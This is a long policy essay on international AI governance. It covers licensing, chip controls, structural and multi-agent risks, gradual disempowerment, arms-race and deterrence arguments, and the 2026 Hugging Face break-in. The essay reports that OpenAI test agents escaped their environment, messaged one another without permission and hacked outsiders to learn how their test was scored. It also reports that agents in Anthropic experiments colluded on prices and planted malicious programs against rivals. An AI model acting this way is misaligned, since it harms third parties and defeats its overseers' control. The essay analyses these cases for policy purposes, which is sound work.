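Under the unilateralist's curse, halving the number of developers from twenty to ten lowers the chance of a bad release from 64% to 40%, and so does halving each developer's error rate from 5% to 2.5%. Licensing can reduce both the number of decision-makers and their error rate, because developers would need a regulator's approval before training or releasing a powerful model, and one careful decision would replace many. But if five countries each ran a licensing system with its own 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one approved the bad release would be 23%. Licensing also has to cover the models that pose the risk. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reported in August 2026 that it had not so far been extended to open ones.

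Controls on chips limit the number of developers and need fewer inspectors, because very few companies make advanced AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes also capping the size of training runs, on the grounds that more capable models require larger runs. As a precedent, it cites the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a verbal one, but outsiders would still need a way to monitor it.

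Chip controls do little about models that already exist, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. Chip controls can therefore delay a dangerous open model, but not contain it once it exists.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization to address gaps in regulation between countries. It would certify jurisdictions, not companies. National regulators would still deal with the developers, which would protect trade secrets, and the organisation would check that each country's rules and supervision met a common minimum. Countries that could not afford to monitor companies could ask the organisation to do it for them.

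Members would enforce the scheme through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country might have to write these penalties into its own law to be certified. This would counter the usual temptation to go easy on outsiders, because a member that did so would risk its own certification. Members could escape the duty to punish only by agreeing to drop it together. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, compare the import ban to aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from countries without international certification. They also warn that international standard-setting is slow, while frontier AI develops quickly.

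The scheme would work best on countries that want to sell AI products abroad. It would have less effect on the United States or China, whose home markets are large enough for them to withstand exclusion from foreign ones. It does not cover military AI. An import ban also cannot stop a criminal from downloading a free model, so certification has to prevent the model's release.

Of these remedies, only stronger defences still work after a model is released. They protect against open models, stolen models and resold access, without anyone having to identify the reckless actor in advance. AI also helps to strengthen defences. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, notes that the Linux project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

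However, fixes can help attackers. Epoch AI found that the open model GLM-5.3 could take public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defence then depends on how quickly the slowest organisations update. Defence is much harder in biology, where no one can distribute protection against a new disease overnight. Restricting release makes most sense for dangers of that kind, but it also makes sense for software because it gives defenders a head start.

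### How long does restriction buy?

The existing estimates measure the time between comparable models, but not what defenders achieve in that time. Anthropic's restriction of access to Mythos Preview offers a way to measure this. Researchers could give every new open model the same private hacking tests and record when one first matches Mythos Preview. They could then count how many of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were fixed on users' machines by that date. Laboratories could help by telling auditors when a model first passed each test internally, because the lag starts then rather than at the public launch.

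In a second experiment, a team working in a secure facility could try to retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro to restore the hacking skills that Moonshot says it removed, and measure the cost. If a few thousand dollars were enough, leaving dangerous data out of training would delay misuse by only days. If retraining took most of the cost of training a new model, developers could publish weights with much less risk.

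Investigators could also record which model attackers used in a representative sample of incidents. If most used resold access to closed models, limits on open weights would give defenders little extra time, however long the lag. To judge chip controls, researchers could compare how far developers with and without access to advanced chips trail the frontier, allowing for differences in money and staff. They would have to repeat all of this work for biology, because six months may be enough to update a browser but is far too short to prepare hospitals for a new pathogen.

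## The view that some harms come from no single actor

Licensing, chip controls and certification are meant to stop somebody from building or releasing a dangerous AI system. They cannot prevent a harm to which thousands of people and companies each contribute a little by using AI in ways that are lawful and make sense for them, perhaps without any developer having been reckless.

### Accident, misuse and structure

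Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that most people sorted AI risks into only two kinds, accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, somebody uses a system unethically, for example to fake a video. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and so on remedies aimed at one party, such as training the engineer better or punishing the forger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. They added a third category, structural risks, for which the danger would stay about the same even if one party changed its behaviour.

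One historical example is the railways before the First World War. On one disputed account, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to spread a war that most of them entered for defensive reasons. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it made hidden nuclear submarines easy to track. A state that feared losing its missiles might strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

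Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off its emergency braking system because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing their unit. These pressures help explain the crash, but ordinary liability suits the case well because Uber could have prevented the crash on its own by leaving the system on.

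Calling a harm "structural" can therefore excuse too much. In a discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody was in the wrong. One simple test is whether better behaviour by any one party would have prevented the harm. If so, a rule for that party may be enough, whatever pressure it was under.

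### Side effects that outgrow institutions

AI may produce many harms that fail this test because it is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Dafoe's *AI Governance* defines such a technology as one that many activities can use and that leads to further inventions in each of them. Such technologies usually make economies richer, but they also take wealth and power from some groups. The losers are often hard to identify beforehand, so they cannot easily insure themselves or write contracts to cover the loss.

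Public institutions could step in, but only if their powers cover all the side effects. Dafoe asks whether an institution covers the right territory and subjects, legitimately represents the people affected, has enough technical and administrative skill, and can change the incentives of those who cause the harm. Traffic safety agencies come close to meeting these criteria for self-driving cars, although they would have to learn to test driving software and prepare for a hacker taking over a whole fleet. It is harder to say which agency should oversee a market in which AI agents from thousands of companies trade with one another, because a competition authority, a consumer agency and a financial regulator would each see only part of it.

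### When systems with different owners interact

In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, US shares briefly lost about $1 trillion. According to the US regulators who investigated, one fund's program was selling futures contracts at a rate tied to recent trading volume, without regard to price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. A five-second pause in futures trading was enough for prices to start recovering. A price limit in the fund's program might also have prevented the crash, so even this famous case may be partly due to a single actor.

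In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that AI agents could bring such feedback loops to ordinary shopping. Suppose 1,000 households use shopping agents, and two shops sell the same product for $10. Each shop can serve 600 customers a day.

1. Shop A cuts its price to $9.90. Few people would notice, but all 1,000 agents switch to it at once.
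2. Shop A cannot serve them all, so its pricing agent raises the price to $11.
3. All 1,000 agents move to shop B, which is still charging $10. It is overwhelmed too and raises its price to $12.
4. The agents return to shop A, and the cycle continues.

The two shops together could have served everyone at the original price. Every agent did what its owner wanted, and removing any one household's agent would have left 999 others doing the same thing.

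*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) produced all three:

- Miscoordination: agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.
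- Conflict: three agents each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking accounts and planting disguised malicious programs.
- Collusion: between three and eight agents competed to sell goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

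The agents in each experiment ran on Anthropic's models, and similar agents tend to make the same choice. In another Anthropic test, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a project the same name. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and makers. Some of the failures may also fade as models improve. Anthropic ran the software conflict 120 times with each model. With the recent model Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or not at all. But more capable models were not always more peaceful, since some locked out their rivals before negotiating.

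Testing each agent alone would miss many of these harms. A pricing agent tested alone has no other agent to collude with, and a shopping agent that always finds the lowest price would pass. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading failures. Developers' published safety reports contain very few tests of groups, according to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), although many agents had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in that July. A company that uses agents also cannot easily test the whole system, because it cannot inspect or copy the other agents that its own will interact with.

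### How human influence could fade

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much slower process. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people's work, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI took over most of the work, the dependence would end, and votes and strikes would have less force.

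About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. A company that hands its purchasing or hiring decisions to AI may save money, and competition will push its rivals to do the same. Young people then have less reason to train for that work, so AI is more likely to take over the rest of it. As wages shrink relative to the economy, people control a smaller share of spending, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

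Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep such an idea circulating. Kulveit and colleagues give the mild example of Sydney, a moody persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users could easily get other companies' models to imitate the persona.

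For states, the argument is that a government has less reason to look after its citizens if it loses less when they do badly. Suppose a government collects 100 in tax, 80 from people and 20 from companies. Closing schools would save it 5 but eventually cut people's incomes by a tenth, costing it 8 in tax, so it has a selfish reason to keep them open. If AI companies came to pay 80 and people only 20, closing schools would cost it 2 in tax and leave it 3 better off. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and be less accountable to them. Automated police and armies would remove another check on governments, because human officers can refuse an order.

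Using one of these systems to repair another can make matters worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Likewise, a government that protected its citizens from manipulative AI content would gain more control over what they read.

In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say over anything important. In the harsher one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. The harsher outcome would also require governments to stop supporting their citizens while the economy boomed. Both would result from a collective action problem like the one behind climate change. Each company considers what it saves by replacing staff with AI and ignores its tiny contribution to people's overall loss of influence, and a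 company that kept all its staff would hardly slow the trend.

### Why liability struggles

Courts usually ask whether a harm would have happened without the defendant's act. In the shopping example, all 1,000 owners could truthfully answer yes. If a court divided a loss of $20,000 equally among them, each would owe $20, which is less than it would cost to claim it.

Courts have sometimes found a way around such problems. In 1980 California's Supreme Court heard a case about a harmful drug that many companies had sold. The victims could not show which company had made the drug their mothers took, so the court let them claim damages from the manufacturers according to market share. But those companies had all sold something harmful, whereas a company that replaces its purchasing department with software has usually done nothing wrong. The harm that Kulveit and colleagues fear might also take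 decades to appear. A court might then have no wrongful act to judge and no date from which to measure the damage.

Even when the harm is sudden, investigators may be unable to combine each company's records of its own agents into one account of what happened. Reid and colleagues propose shared logs that nobody can secretly alter, with each company signing the entries for its own agents. These logs would help a court find a careless company if there was one, but not if every entry showed an agent behaving as it should.

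### Would people notice and adapt?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse. In these accounts, people slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and resist. People also act on what they expect, as when a rumour leads depositors to empty a sound bank. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause political upheaval before the technology arrives.

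Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect it to weaken. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so whether people would adapt may depend on whether they organised while their work still gave them bargaining power. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but an early upheaval could also do a lot of harm.

Another objection is that people became richer and freer after the Industrial Revolution, despite similar fears. Dafoe replies that machines then made human labour more valuable, and that states came to need educated and willing citizens. The invention of farming did not improve people's lives so obviously. Dafoe's reply shows why the past two centuries may be a poor guide to AI's effects, but it doesn't show that AI will replace more human work than it makes more valuable.

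Wage data from the next few years may not settle the matter either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. Rising wages would then fit both their theory and the optimists' view, so the theory would be hard to test until automation is nearly complete.

### Watching whole systems

Somebody has to watch the whole market to catch fast failures. Reid and colleagues suggest monitoring how closely agents' actions move together, along with joint tests, shared incident reports, compulsory delays before transactions, and automatic pauses like those on stock exchanges. In the shopping example, a fixed delay would only postpone the rush. If each agent instead waited a random time of up to a day, about 42 would switch each hour, and shop A could adjust its price before it sold out. No household would want its own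 agent to wait while others took the bargains, so the rule would have to cover everyone.

Pauses cannot stop a decline that takes decades. To counter such a decline, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring that humans make critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue progressively. They regard these limits mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade limits that are more expensive, and countries that adopt them could fall behind those that do not. Since nobody can list the harms in advance, regulators would also need authority to revise the rules as evidence came in. That authority carries the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it gives the state more power over citizens when they may have less influence on it. Regular votes to renew the authority would be a sensible precaution.

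### Measuring a loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of laws. Some measures of adoption already exist. Reid and colleagues cite research from Britain's AI Security Institute on one common type of tool for AI agents, in which signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. But adoption can grow without people losing much influence, since a board that can easily overrule its AI system has given up little, however many decisions the system makes.

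A better measure would be whether people can still change the outcome. Companies and public agencies could reverse a random sample of AI decisions each year and record what each reversal required and whether it lasted. Political scientists could check whether governments still follow public opinion as taxes on wages provide less of their revenue. If governments do, the argument about states is much weaker than Kulveit and colleagues think.

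Researchers could study interacting systems by running the same agents alone, in groups of identical agents, and in groups that mix agents from several developers. If mixed groups rarely failed, mixing agents would be an easy safeguard. Investigators of real incidents could also record whether better behaviour by any one party would have prevented the harm. If it nearly always would have, liability and ordinary safety rules could prevent most of these harms. If it often would not have, regulators would need the power to monitor and pause whole systems.

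## The case against treating AI risks as an international problem

Certifying countries, pausing development together and monitoring whole markets would all require governments to agree on limits and keep to them. Opponents of such agreements disagree with one another about AI. Some expect its harms to fall mainly where people use it, and think each country can deal with its own. Others think AI may determine which country dominates, and would rather stay ahead than rely on a rival's promise. Supporters of deterrence fear the same disaster as supporters of a treaty, but they trust threats more than a treaty to prevent it.

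### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity and the internet, technologies that can transform society but spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

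Narayanan and Kapoor argue against an international approach on the grounds that AI accidents do their harm locally. If a government lets hospitals use unsafe diagnostic software, the software harms that country's own patients, and its voters will blame the government. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no clear reason for countries to race each other to the bottom on safety. They compare civilian AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs, but they did not race to build unsafe power stations, because the danger was local and the public objected. Their argument does not cover military AI.

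Suppose lax rules would save a country $20 million and cause $50 million of expected harm. If nine-tenths of the harm falls at home, the country loses $45 million to save $20 million, so it will tighten its rules without a treaty. If nine-tenths falls abroad, it loses only $5 million, so it will keep the lax rules. The country breaks even when 40% of the harm falls at home. The normal-technology view assumes that for most AI accidents the domestic share is well above 40%, so it gives little weight to harm abroad.

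Nuclear power is an imperfect example of local harm, because fallout from Chernobyl spread across much of Europe in 1986. Within months, governments had agreed treaties on reporting accidents and helping one another, but they left national regulators to supervise power stations. The episode therefore supports the case for only modest international cooperation.

Misuse is harder to keep local, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that restricting the technology would not work for long. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and dangerous abilities become widely available within months of first appearing in the most advanced models. A government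 trying to contain them would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. Even then, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the effort.

They would instead invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the early internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and got better at patching them. Automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders have gained more than attackers because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. In biology, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not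 an attacker used AI.

But resilience also has collective problems. DNA screening is a weakest-link problem, because a buyer refused by one supplier can try another in a country with looser rules. Finding flaws in shared software is closer to a global public good. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs many more participants than restriction does, and that the US government is bad at coordinating them. Their policy would need many small agreements, some of them international, instead of one large one.

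*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) revises part of that view in response to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. It says that OpenAI could have prevented the break-in with known methods of AI control, which limit what an agent can do even if its aims are bad. It calls for making companies liable for what their agents do and for setting standards for how they organise their safety work. It also admits that the earlier version of the view paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, trusted companies too much to take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly abilities such as hacking could improve.

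The admission about testing matters most for the case against international rules. Hospital and car regulators see an AI system when somebody wants to use it there, but the developer of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was still testing them. Liability could fill this gap if the victims can take the developer to court and the developer can afford the damages. Both conditions are easier to meet when the victims and the developer are in the same country.

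*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes more of the theory. It rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that control is enough without alignment. If it is right, national regulators will have less time to learn from small accidents before a large one.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that the 2026 incidents support their expectation of early warnings, because the public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. Their theory would be much weaker if an AI system did grave damage in several countries with no smaller incident of the same kind beforehand, or if a country kept lax rules for years because most of the victims lived elsewhere.

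### Staying ahead

Supporters of a national lead doubt that a rival would keep an agreement on AI. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. If a rival did the same with AI, the country that kept the agreement could fall behind in a technology that might decide future wars. American advocates of deregulation usually say it is necessary to keep pace with China (Fortune, 2026).

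The best reason to want a lead is that it gives a country time for safety work. A country twelve months ahead could spend six months on safety tests and still finish first. If it signed a twelve-month pause that its rival secretly ignored, it would lose its lead and have no time left for tests. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this reasoning, since a leader that can see it is far ahead takes more precautions than one that is barely in front.

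*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, adds that a country should not slow work on its defensive abilities while its adversaries improve their offensive ones. On this view, the danger of AI is a reason for a country to stay ahead of its adversaries.

The argument is weaker for a short lead than for a long one. Most estimates put the best open-weight models, which are largely Chinese, between three and ten months behind the best closed models. A country with a six-month lead cannot spend six months on safety and stay ahead. A national lead also does not give each company in that country time to spare. If an American developer is eight months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor but one month ahead of another American developer, it can delay by only a month without falling behind, unless a domestic rule slows both American companies.

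People who want an American lead in AI also disagree about what leading means. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes a split over whether national security justifies restricting access to the most advanced American models. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, warned that restrictions would undercut the strategy for winning the race. The United States should sell its models and chips widely if the goal is for the world to run on American technology, but wide sales could shorten its lead if the goal is to have abilities that China lacks.

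People who prefer a national lead to an international pact either discount a disaster that would strike everyone or judge it less likely or less terrible than a rival's victory. The race models treat this preference as a high level of enmity, which makes both sides less careful. The argument that a lead improves safety would fail if a country with a comfortable lead used almost none of it to take precautions. The Hugging Face break-in is an early warning sign of this, because it came from OpenAI, a leading developer in the leading country, and Kapoor and Narayanan blame inadequate controls. One incident cannot show whether a longer lead would have made OpenAI more careful, but it does show that being ahead of China was not enough to prevent the break-in.

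Opponents of a treaty can still support other forms of cooperation. The R Street Institute (2023), an American think tank, points to professional institutions and nongovernmental bodies, which already develop norms for the use of AI and help coordinate responses to its risks. These bodies can spread good practice among willing companies, but they cannot stop a government that thinks it is in a race.

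### The charge of regulatory capture

Opponents of joint limits also suspect the companies that ask for them of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. In October 2025 Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. In March 2026 Sacks objected to a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips abroad, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy site.

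Certification can favor large AI companies even if everyone who supports it is honest. Suppose certifying a model costs $20 million. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of that revenue, while a startup with $40 million would spend half its money. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes this point about Sam Altman's proposal for a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff for such a process, which startups and open-source developers lack.

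Rules can exempt small developers by applying only above a certain amount of training compute, but the threshold is hard to set. In October 2026 Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. In the post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more startups. Congress could raise it as the frontier advances, but then a model that counted as dangerous one year could later be exempt, even though it could do just as much harm. Sacks's objection is strongest if only the newest abilities are dangerous. If the danger comes from harmful abilities becoming cheap to develop, a rule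 that never covered smaller companies would miss much of the problem.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that regulation can restrain corporate power as well as protect it, depending on its content. In August, Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies. But slowing every frontier company equally can still benefit the leader. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the most capable team still wins when every team keeps to the same minimum level of safety.

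In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but does not want Anthropic to set the pace for everyone, because it is winning the race. Letting public officials write the rules would address that objection. Stratechery's *Technology and Society* objects to the plan itself, calling it unrealistic and mostly geared to political control of AI.

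Sacks, who says that fear of AI is "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), would rely on developers and courts. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down themselves if they think they are moving too fast, and that product liability can punish developers that do harm (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The European Union's strict liability rules for products, including software, are due to apply from 9 December 2026.

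Telling each company to slow down on its own ignores the competition between them. Legal liability works better because it makes carelessness more expensive for all of them, though no company can be made to pay more than it has.

The accusers also have interests in this dispute. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) notes that Sacks and others on the White House AI team come from wealthy Silicon Valley interests. It also raises the question of whether Anthropic is hypocritical to express fear of AI while raising billions to advance it. Albergotti, a technology editor who has long covered the industry, thinks the fear is genuine.

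Measuring what rules do would be a better test of Sacks's charge than judging companies' motives, since a company can propose a good rule out of self-interest or sincerely propose one that happens to protect it. Sacks would have a strong case if certification drove out small developers without reducing serious incidents. The charge would look much weaker if the largest companies bore most of the cost and delay, and newcomers kept gaining ground on them.

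### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that a state could use superintelligence to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it. Either outcome would threaten every other state, so each has a reason to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. AI projects are also vulnerable to cyberattack. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say it may soon exist, and deny that they are calling for attacks.

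MAIM changes the race because a state that bids for dominance can expect to lose more than it gains. Suppose state A would have to spend 30 on a project. If the project succeeded, A would gain 100 and B would lose 100. B can mount a cyberattack that stops the project 80% of the time, with an expected loss to B of 10 from retaliation. B would attack, because doing so prevents an expected loss of 80. A therefore expects to gain only 20 from the project, less than the 30 it would spend, so it never starts. The same reasoning applies to B if the roles are reversed, so both hold back without a treaty or trust.

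Barrett argued that countries must punish one another because no world government will do it for them. MAIM is an extreme version of that idea. MAIM also challenges Tan's assumption that a rival will deploy regardless, since a state that can stop its rival has an option besides leading and following.

Small changes in the figures can undo the result. If A improves its security so that the attack works only half the time, A expects 50 and goes ahead. B still attacks, because it expects to avoid a loss of 50 by giving up 10, so there is both a race and a campaign of sabotage. If cyberattacks stop working altogether, B could fire missiles at A's data centres. Suppose this would work 90% of the time but carry a risk of war that B counts as a loss of 200. B would not strike to avoid a loss of 100, so A would ignore the threat. But B would strike if it thought A's success would mean a loss of 1,000.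 A might not know which loss B expected, and a wrong guess could lead to war.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that deterrence is better than racing because it slows both sides down, but that AI could improve surveillance and security until covert sabotage no longer worked. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile attacks, which the paper argues is dangerously unstable.

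*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines the same arrangement under the name "Threat of Sabotage". Most of the conditions below come from its analysis.

| What deterrence needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Projects that rivals can see | A state finds a way to train powerful AI in secret or with little compute |
| A clear red line, announced in advance | AI improves gradually, so no single step marks a bid for dominance |
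| The means and the will to attack | Governments are slow to prepare, or leaders refuse to give the order |
| Attacks with lasting effect | The project recovers and is harder to attack again |
| Security that stops criminals but not rival states | Better protection against theft also blocks sabotage |
| Limited escalation | The victim treats sabotage as an act of war |

The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A state retaliates with nuclear weapons after an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival's project succeeds, based on incomplete intelligence. A false alarm during the Cold War could have started a war, but deterrence did not require regular attacks. MAIM might require repeated attacks, each of which could be a mistake.

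Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making escalation less likely by agreeing on which responses are less severe than others and by building data centres far from cities. They also propose measures to keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists. Those measures are necessary because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so deterrence based on threats to a few large data centres would not contain it.

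American developers openly train ever more powerful models. Rival states either do not yet see this as a bid for dominance or are not deterring it. More decisive evidence against MAIM would be a project that a rival recognised as a bid for dominance but could not stop, or an act of sabotage that led to military retaliation. A powerful model from a laboratory that foreign intelligence services had overlooked would also count against it.

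At a conference in November 2026, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as those that predict protein shapes. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Hendrycks used to favour narrower technical rules but says the companies blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated while the largest runs need enormous data centres, but it would become more plausible if ordinary computers could do the same work.

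### Where the objections conflict

Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology and someone who wants to win the AI race can oppose the same licensing bill, but their reasons are incompatible. If AI's benefits arrive slowly, as people learn to use it, then a few months' lead in building models matters little, and a country can regulate carefully without losing much. But regulators for hospitals and banks are not enough if a few months could decide who dominates the world. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes this disagreement explicit by saying that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but because AI is *not* normal.

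If the United States moved far enough ahead to expect lasting dominance, it would also give China its strongest reason to carry out the sabotage that deterrence relies on. Tighter security would protect the American lead from theft and sabotage, but it would also remove the vulnerability that is supposed to keep both countries cautious. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore contrasts its approach with calls to seize a monopoly.

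Resilience and deterrence conflict when a government discovers a flaw in widely used software. The government can have the flaw fixed, which protects hospitals and power grids at home and abroad, or keep it secret for use against a rival's data centre, but it cannot do both for long.

Of these positions, deterrence comes closest to an international agreement. For the threat to work, each state has to tell the other which projects it will not tolerate, reveal enough of its own work to show that it has no such project, and respond predictably if the other starts one. States that did all this would have most of what an arms-control agreement provides, even if they never signed one.

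## Do the harms reach outsiders and other countries?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the accidents a country allows to hurt mostly its own people. If they are right, the country has good reason to regulate AI well without a treaty. But in several incidents in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic interfered with computer systems and websites that belonged to outsiders, some of them abroad. The developers were running these agents themselves, so it is clearer who could have prevented the harm than when criminals misuse an open model.

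### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and ran the agents in an environment it believed was isolated. Errors in the test had made some tasks impossible, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research describe the attack in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged messages that OpenAI had not meant to allow, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

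Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible, and reported it to the police. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were probably the attackers until 20 July, after an alert on its own systems. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

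OpenAI had missed earlier chances to step in. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but they decided it could continue. OpenAI now says some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The agents copied four private code repositories and gained access to five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models. The company still had to rebuild systems, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. The agents also used login details that other people had accidentally exposed online, and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

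OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so American authorities could respond. In August a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. The state claims that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 loss-of-control incidents but made only 27 public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

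The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments, which is close to how an economist would describe an externality. OpenAI replied that California's suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

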